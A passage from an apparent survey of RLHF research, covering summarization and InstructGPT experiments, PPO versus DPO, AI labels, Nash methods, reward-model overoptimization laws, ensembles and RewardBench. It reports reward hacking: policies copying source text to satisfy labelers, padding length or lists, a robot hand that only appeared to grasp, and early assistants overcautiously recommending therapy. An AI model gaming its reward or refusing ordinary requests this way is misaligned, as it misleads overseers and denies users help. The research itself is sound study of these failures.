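The first tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 labels, judges preferred the trained policy to the original model on 88% of passages for the happy style and 86% for the descriptive style. For the happy style, they also preferred it 77% of the time over a policy trained on scores from an automatic sentiment classifier. Policies trained on 20,000 labels did no better than those trained on 5,000.

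The second set of tasks was to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels for each. For every pair of models, three labelers compared summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided which was better. The RLHF policy beat a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. It also beat the human-written summaries, for 96% of posts and 84% of articles.

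The researchers found that last result worrying. It happened because the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A baseline that just returned the first three sentences beat the policy in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found no unsupported statements in 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries. The supervised model produced 8 and 19 accurate summaries, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. When RLHF started from the supervised model, the resulting policy copied much less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate.

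The instructions told labelers to penalize errors and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copied text, a fast way to confirm accuracy. The training worked in the sense that these labelers strongly preferred the policy's summaries, but the summaries weren't what the researchers had wanted. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks of the labeling process.

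Fresh labels seemed to matter here too. A policy trained with new labels for its latest summaries as training went on won about 65% of comparisons against one trained only on labels for the original model's summaries. Fresh labels made no difference on the style tasks. The evidence is noisy, though. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons with one trained on 30,000.

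### Better instructions, better summaries

The following year, much of the same team tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches so they could check quality between batches. They gathered 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

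Labelers preferred the smaller RLHF policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger RLHF policy did better still. Labelers also graded summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the larger policy's summaries an overall grade of 7 45% of the time. That figure was 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. The larger policy improved on accuracy and coherence, and most of all on coverage of the post's important points.

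The RLHF policies had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. The researchers adjusted for length and found that labelers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before the adjustment. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the supervised model.

The policies also worked on news articles, which they had never been trained to summarize. Labelers rated the larger policy almost as highly as a model of equal size fine-tuned on news summaries, although the policy's summaries were only about half as long. This makes it less likely that the policy had learned only tricks specific to Reddit.

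Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have their labelers write a set of demonstrations equivalent to the comparisons they collected. The supervised model instead learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, while the RLHF policy benefited from thousands of hours of careful paid labeling. The experiment therefore shows that good comparisons beat ordinary demonstrations, but not whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

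### InstructGPT: a small model preferred to a large one

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a wider range of tasks than summarization. They used prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into a test interface, mostly requests to generate text, answer questions or brainstorm. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, using the labels described earlier. Labelers then evaluated the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

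Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers, so some of the gap came from GPT-3 not treating the prompt as a request for an answer. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a stronger baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone. This result is the best measure here of what training on comparisons added to training on demonstrations.

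A second group of labelers, hired through the same companies, had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers, so the policy had not fitted only the habits of those 40 people. But the new labelers were also paid contractors judging responses to other people's prompts, and a customer might have wanted something that no labeler could infer from the prompt.

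The researchers tested truthfulness separately. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though its 1.3-billion-parameter version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. So labelers' preference for that small model over the large GPT-3 does not show that it is more truthful.

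Other results were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and much more when instructed to be toxic. It did not improve on measures of social bias. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave an answer that treated the premise as true and listed several theories. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that no one could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility.

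RLHF also lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible endings to passages (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining updates into PPO. This raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and made the other declines smaller, without making labelers like the answers less. Raising the KL penalty instead lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

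Those benchmarks were also a poor guide to what customers wanted. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks, FLAN and T0. The resulting models won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the supervised baseline. Most tasks in such collections have a short, checkable answer, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or ideas.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and fresh labels

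Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported Anthropic's version of this training a month after InstructGPT. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

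The two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, which means it systematically favored the wrong reply. Training on both kinds largely solved this for big reward models. Policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained for both.

Some early policies were overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their own procedure. Refusing easily earns a good harmlessness score, and crowdworkers had always picked the worse reply in the harmlessness conversations, so the later turns contained few examples of an excellent answer to a harmful request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

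Their results suggest that an alignment tax is not inevitable. Small models scored lower on standard benchmarks after RLHF, but larger models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on questions asked without examples and held steady on questions asked with them. Since the two teams used different benchmarks and procedures, the difference from InstructGPT can't be attributed to any single cause.

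The team also tested repeated collection, in which crowdworkers judged replies from new policies about once a week. To separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One used only comparisons of the earliest model's replies. The other used equal parts from that model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy's replies. This is firmer evidence for repeated collection on text than the earlier studies had, and it supports the practice Meta later adopted for Llama 2.

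Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the test may not represent real tasks. They had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and crowdworkers often chose replies with links to nonexistent pages. Preference training still improved the larger models' truthfulness as measured by the TruthfulQA benchmark.

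### PPO against DPO

All three later language experiments used PPO. After DPO appeared in 2023, it achieved many of the best results on academic benchmarks, and researchers began to ask whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble. From this point, evaluation relies mostly on automatic tests and other language models.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to programming. They attributed PPO's earlier weak results partly to poor settings, and found that it needed normalized advantages, large batches and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the policy. Their largest model, with 34 billion parameters, solved 22.4% of a set of competition programming problems when allowed ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples. DeepMind's AlphaCode, with 41 billion, had solved 16.4%. Programs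 check the solutions, so this result doesn't depend on human judgment. But the two systems also differ in their underlying models, so the gain can't be credited to PPO alone.

They also gave a reason why DPO might favor answers missing from its preference data. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the data contains one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B has probability zero, even if the policy gives C 90% of the time. The optimum of PPO's objective can't include C, because the KL penalty for an answer the reference model never gives is infinite. In a toy experiment with eight possible answers per prompt, DPO raised the probability of an answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

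Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more closely matched comparison. They started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and trained it with each method on the same five preference datasets. They then measured the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average was 0.7 points higher. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's for each dataset, in points:

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Overall |
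|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher overall on every dataset, but coding was the only skill that improved on all five. Its average advantage in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, and it made the model less truthful on four of the five. The choice of data mattered more. With DPO alone, the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, from a starting point of 56.8. No human judges evaluated these results, and part of the score for following instructions comes from a language model's judgments.

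Newer work suggests that much of PPO's advantage comes from training on the current policy's own answers instead of a fixed set. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), as reported by Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found that refreshing the answer-writing model every few updates worked as well as fully online training and much better than using a fixed dataset. Image generators show the same pattern. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), DPO on freshly generated pairs beat the original model more often than DPO on a fixed dataset did, with win rates 3 to 19 points higher on five metrics.

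Developers may not always need new labels to improve a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model as the policy's answers drift away from the labeled ones. With a one-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, two versions of the correction won 62.9% and 70.4% of comparisons, while ordinary PPO won 57.0%. GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training data and judged the results, so it is unknown whether people would see the same improvement.

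### Human labels against AI labels

Replacing the human labelers is a bigger change than replacing the algorithm. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. It compared the resulting policies with policies trained on human labels for both.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found that policies trained on each performed comparably. Training with AI labels improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the labeling model was the same size as the policy, or was the same model the policy started from. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human raters in such studies have judged AI-labeled policies equal to or better than human-labeled ones. This is stronger evidence than most recent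 comparisons provide, because in those an AI both labels the training data and judges the results.

Equal win rates on three familiar tasks don't make human and AI labels interchangeable. Two policies can please raters for different reasons, and a language model's labels can contain mistakes that raters also overlook. AI labels may also contribute less than they appear to. Tsai and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent gain from AI feedback comes from using a weaker model to write the demonstrations than to give the feedback. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did better than the full pipelines they studied.

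In the dataset comparison by Ivison and colleagues, AI labels led to higher benchmark scores. The best AI-labeled dataset, UltraFeedback, brought the model to 61.0. The best human-labeled one, HH-RLHF, brought it to 58.1, despite having more than twice as many pairs. But those datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it offers both kinds of label. GPT-4's labels led to a score of 56.9 and human labels to 56.2, a gap too small to show which kind is better, especially since the GPT-4 set had about twice as many pairs.

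Training on human votes can also make a model behave in ways its developers don't want. After training on votes from the 2024 edition of Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues took this as a sign that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. People who want a request fulfilled probably vote against most refusals. Those votes accurately record their preferences, but a safety benchmark measures something else.

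AI labels are also a weaker substitute for a particular person's judgment. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and had it predict that buyer's other choices. It was right 61.6% of the time and better than chance for 79% of buyers. The researchers judged this accuracy useful for early diagnosis but too low to replace human evaluation. GPT-4o-mini was small and dated by 2026, and a stronger model might do better. Even so, a labeler that predicts the average rater well may predict an individual user's choices poorly.

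### Trials of Nash methods

Nash learning replaces the single score with a contest between policies, which should help when preferences run in a circle. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), introduced by Rosset and colleagues in 2024, is a practical version. In 2026, Tsai and colleagues, at the chip-design software company Synopsys, published an independent replication, using experiments they had run in 2024. Each of three rounds had the same steps:

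1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a stronger "teacher" model adds one of its own.
2. An annotator, usually GPT-4o, grades all the answers against a written guideline.
3. The program keeps pairs whose grades differ by a wide enough margin and mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, taking its own state at the start of the round as the reference model.

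The researchers tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, using GPT-4o both to produce the baseline answers and to judge the policies' answers against them. They measured win rates adjusted for answer length. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. The trained Llama model scored above Llama 3.1 70B, although a small model can also score above a larger one from the same family on this test when trained with other methods.

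Each figure comes from a single run. The larger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, graded the candidates and then judged the outcome. Tsai and colleagues cite later research showing that judges favor models trained on their own output. They also cite a study in which a fixed, specially crafted text won 86.5% of comparisons on the same benchmark without answering any prompt. When they replaced GPT-4o as annotator with larger open models from the same families as the policies, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. This makes it less likely that the whole improvement came from GPT-4o favoring answers like its own, although GPT-4o still judged the results.

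In a separate set of runs, the researchers removed parts of the procedure. The win rate was 6 to 10 points lower without the teacher's answers, without pairs from earlier rounds, or when only the teacher's answers could count as chosen. Varying the number of the policy's own answers per prompt between one and seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points. The researchers also tried online DPO and another game-based method, with little tuning. Both ended below the untrained model, and the researchers drew no conclusions about them.

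For image generators, *Towards General Preference Alignment* includes a direct comparison in which its Nash method beat both online and fixed-data DPO on all five metrics. These results don't establish whether people would also prefer the Nash method's images.

None of these results tests the main argument for Nash learning. In DNO's practical version, the annotator grades each answer, and grades, like a reward model's scores, can't represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single annotator also can't reproduce a population split 51 to 49. To find out whether a Nash policy serves such a population better, researchers would have to train on labels from people who disagree and then ask each side to judge the answers.

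## Experiments on optimizing a reward model too far

A policy that optimizes a learned reward can improve for a while and then get worse, even as its score on that reward keeps rising. Finding the turning point requires people to judge the policy's answers at many stages of training and for many reward models, which is more labeling than most researchers can afford. So in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of the human labelers.

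### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This is the gold reward model. The rest of the experiment followed the ordinary pipeline:

1. A fine-tuned policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score became the chosen one.
2. The researchers trained other reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
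3. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score as the policy moved away from the reference model.

The proxies learned only from the labels, as an ordinary reward model learns only from people's choices. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the researchers shifted each model's scores to give the starting policy an average of zero. They used no KL penalty in most runs.

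### How the gold reward rises and falls

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a short formula describes the gold score for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization eats into the gain. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.)

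Suppose the best-of-n formula has made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and falls back to zero at 25 nats. If a better proxy halves β, the peak moves to 25 nats and the peak gain doubles. The gain declines more slowly in the reinforcement learning formula, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

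The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it also correctly predicted the gold scores on new data with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

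Random error in the proxy explains only part of these curves. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then also selects for lucky noise, and if both parts are normally distributed, the real share of the gain is

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the noise and the gold score have equal variances, half of the proxy gain is real. The gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did, so this kind of noise cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better among ordinary answers, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

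Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit, and β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

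A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about stronger models. They also warn that the curves may not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

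### The same curve in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a further variant called SLiC. They tried each method with seven different weights on the distance from the reference model, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

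With a loose constraint, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of the first epoch and then declined. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or none when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the exact form of the curve can't be determined from these data.

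The cause differs from that in PPO, where the policy finds answers that a fixed reward model scores wrongly. DPO's loss can reach its minimum even when most of the probability has moved to an answer missing from the data, as in the example from Xu and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues show that this can also happen when two labels on the same pair conflict. Developers may not see the problem in their training statistics, since accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

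The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### How much improvement the labels can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

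√min(log M, K)

The policy's improvement is limited by the information in the preference labels or by how far the policy may move from the reference model, whichever is more restrictive. More labels don't help if the policy has to stay very close to the reference model, and loosening that constraint doesn't help once the policy has used all the information in the labels.

Their model is deliberately simple. Every possible answer has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the reference model's choices are unrelated to them. No method can then gain more than

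σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

over the reference model. The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. When a policy changes, the new average of any quantity f is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of eᶠ. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen answer's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number t. Under the reference model this reward behaves like an ordinary normal draw, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and therefore

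t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The second limit depends on M, the number of comparisons, which involve at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that was not compared gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m), which gives the second limit. Because this limit comes from the number of compared answers, it holds even if every label is correct.

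To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers. With perfect labels, these comparisons rank the whole set. The policy then draws up to about eᴷ relevant answers from the set and returns the highest-ranked. Its gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit when K and p√M are both large. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins works nearly as well once the set is large enough.

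The logarithm makes additional data a slow way to raise the ceiling. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 multiplies it by

√(log 100,000 / log 10,000) = √(11.5 / 9.2) = 1.12

so ten times the labels bring a ceiling about 12% higher. To double it, a developer would need 10¹⁶ comparisons. This calculation leaves out p. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the full expression gives an increase of about 20%. Ten times the data also justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

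The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a decline. Its ideal proxy gives each answer its expected reward given the labels, so optimizing it further may not help but does no harm on average. The gold score falls in experiments because trained reward models rate unfamiliar answers too highly.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and made 300 pairs of answers to each, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score, and examined how that peak depended on M.

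When the labels had no noise, a straight line in √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy, its R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. When noise reversed about a third of the choices, the line in √log M had an R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M. They are weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, because log M fitted almost as well (0.990 with the smallest proxy) and slightly better when that proxy learned from noisy labels. The fitted lines have a free intercept, so they support the shape of the law but not the figure of 12%. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. They have not tested the law on human labels or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

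### What a simulated annotator leaves out

These experiments measure the gap between a proxy reward model and the gold model that supplies its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that their design cannot capture a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. They cite a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. When a gold model is the judge, any answer that raises the gold score counts as an improvement, even if it would fool a person.

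Simulated errors are also easier to overcome than human ones. Researchers imitate disagreement among labelers by reversing some labels at random. These reversals average out as the data grow, unlike the mistakes that labelers share. A gold model trained on human choices may have learned some of those shared mistakes, and it may also have quirks that no person shares.

The gold model and the proxies are also often similar. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both, so their experiments could not reveal any blind spot the models shared. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found a sign of this problem in experiments with human labels. They saw less overoptimization when they judged RLHF policies with a reward model trained on the same labels as the proxies than when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from those labels. The peak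 of a simulated curve is therefore a poor guide to when a developer should stop training on real preferences, though the curve's general shape is more likely to carry over.

### Penalizing distance from the reference model

The usual way to limit over-optimization is a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty reached the same gold score, so the penalty could halt training near the peak score but not raise it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

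A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also reduce the policy's performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization of a single reward model, and the policy then performed significantly worse.

Comparing the policy with a particular model, as the KL penalty does, seems to matter. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which encourages a policy to spread its probability over many answers but needs no reference model. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. With 2.8 billion parameters, the KL penalty kept training stable, while every run with the entropy bonus overoptimized and failed to beat the fine-tuned starting model, even at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower. The results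 come from single runs, so some differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores.

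Suppose four members of an ensemble score a strange answer at about 2 and the fifth scores it at 7, while all five score an ordinary answer at 2.5. The averages are 3.0 and 2.5, so averaging favors the strange answer. Using the lowest score favors the ordinary answer, because the minimums are about 2 and 2.5. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favors the ordinary answer. The strange answer's scores have a variance of 4, so its result drops to 1.0, while the ordinary answer's stays at 2.5.

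The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had at most 1.3 billion. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles led to final gold scores up to about 30% higher than single reward models did, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Part of that advantage arises because the scores were compared at the end, after those for single models had already declined. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and reduced performance almost not at all.

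Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times to produce reward models. These were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining seeds chose different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time. The lowest or middle score across models also means little if each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

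In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by ensembles whose members were pretrained separately won 90% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model's summaries. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute for a gain of less than five percentage points over a single reward model.

No ensemble helped with mistakes that all its members shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list format, but after RLHF against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward measured factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that a growing ensemble removes independent errors, but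 the policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

### Limiting what a high score is worth

Reward shaping changes the score before the policy learns from it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares the answer with one from the reference model:

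training reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is again the logistic function, so the result is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's answer. A lead of 1.5 points gives a probability of 0.82, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Raising the lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from extreme scores.

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model:

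| Training reward | Win rate, adjusted for length | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score standardized by running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| WARM (one model with the averaged weights of five reward models) | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Minmax (score rescaled to between 0 and 1) | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

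The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates the benefit of shaping because it compares the policies after ordinary PPO has collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is a longer period in which stopping training gives a good policy. A stronger KL penalty also raised the win rate in their tests, and with Qwen3-4B-Base ordinary PPO did not collapse. To check the AI judges, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from a separate PAR run. They preferred the policy's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

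### Collecting fresh labels

Unlike these remedies, fresh labels give the reward model new information about the answers the policy has started to write. The theorem of Aouad and colleagues does not apply to such labels, because it assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, each with a new reward model, the final gold gain should rise by β × d × log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the answers, and the researchers trained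 a new proxy.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive when each round restarted from the fine-tuned model, even with a proxy trained only on the latest labels. That proxy had no more data than the first, so the fresher labels must have helped. This agrees with the human comparisons by Bai and colleagues, in which fresh labels worked better than an equal number of old ones. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better.

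The results also depended on which model each round started from. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable option, although it discards what earlier policies had learned. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

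## Tests and inspections of reward models

Developers usually start testing a reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers whose quality is already known, which is faster than training a policy and having people judge it. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, this test can take less than ten minutes.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The first widely used test of reward models was *RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing earns 50%. Leading models' scores soon approached the maximum. Many prompts also came from tests that developers use on finished policies, which makes it harder to tell whether a good score predicts performance on new prompts.

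*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Outside one domain, called Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Random guessing would get 25% of these prompts right. A reward model that scored the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would get only 0.9³, or 73%, right. All four answers belong to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the scores doesn't affect which answer scores highest.

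The final score is the plain average over six domains. The last column gives the 2025 results of the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

| Domain | Prompts | Example | What the right answer does | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | How do Test and one-day cricket differ? | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Explain the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji after every sentence | Obeys the added constraint | 66.3 |
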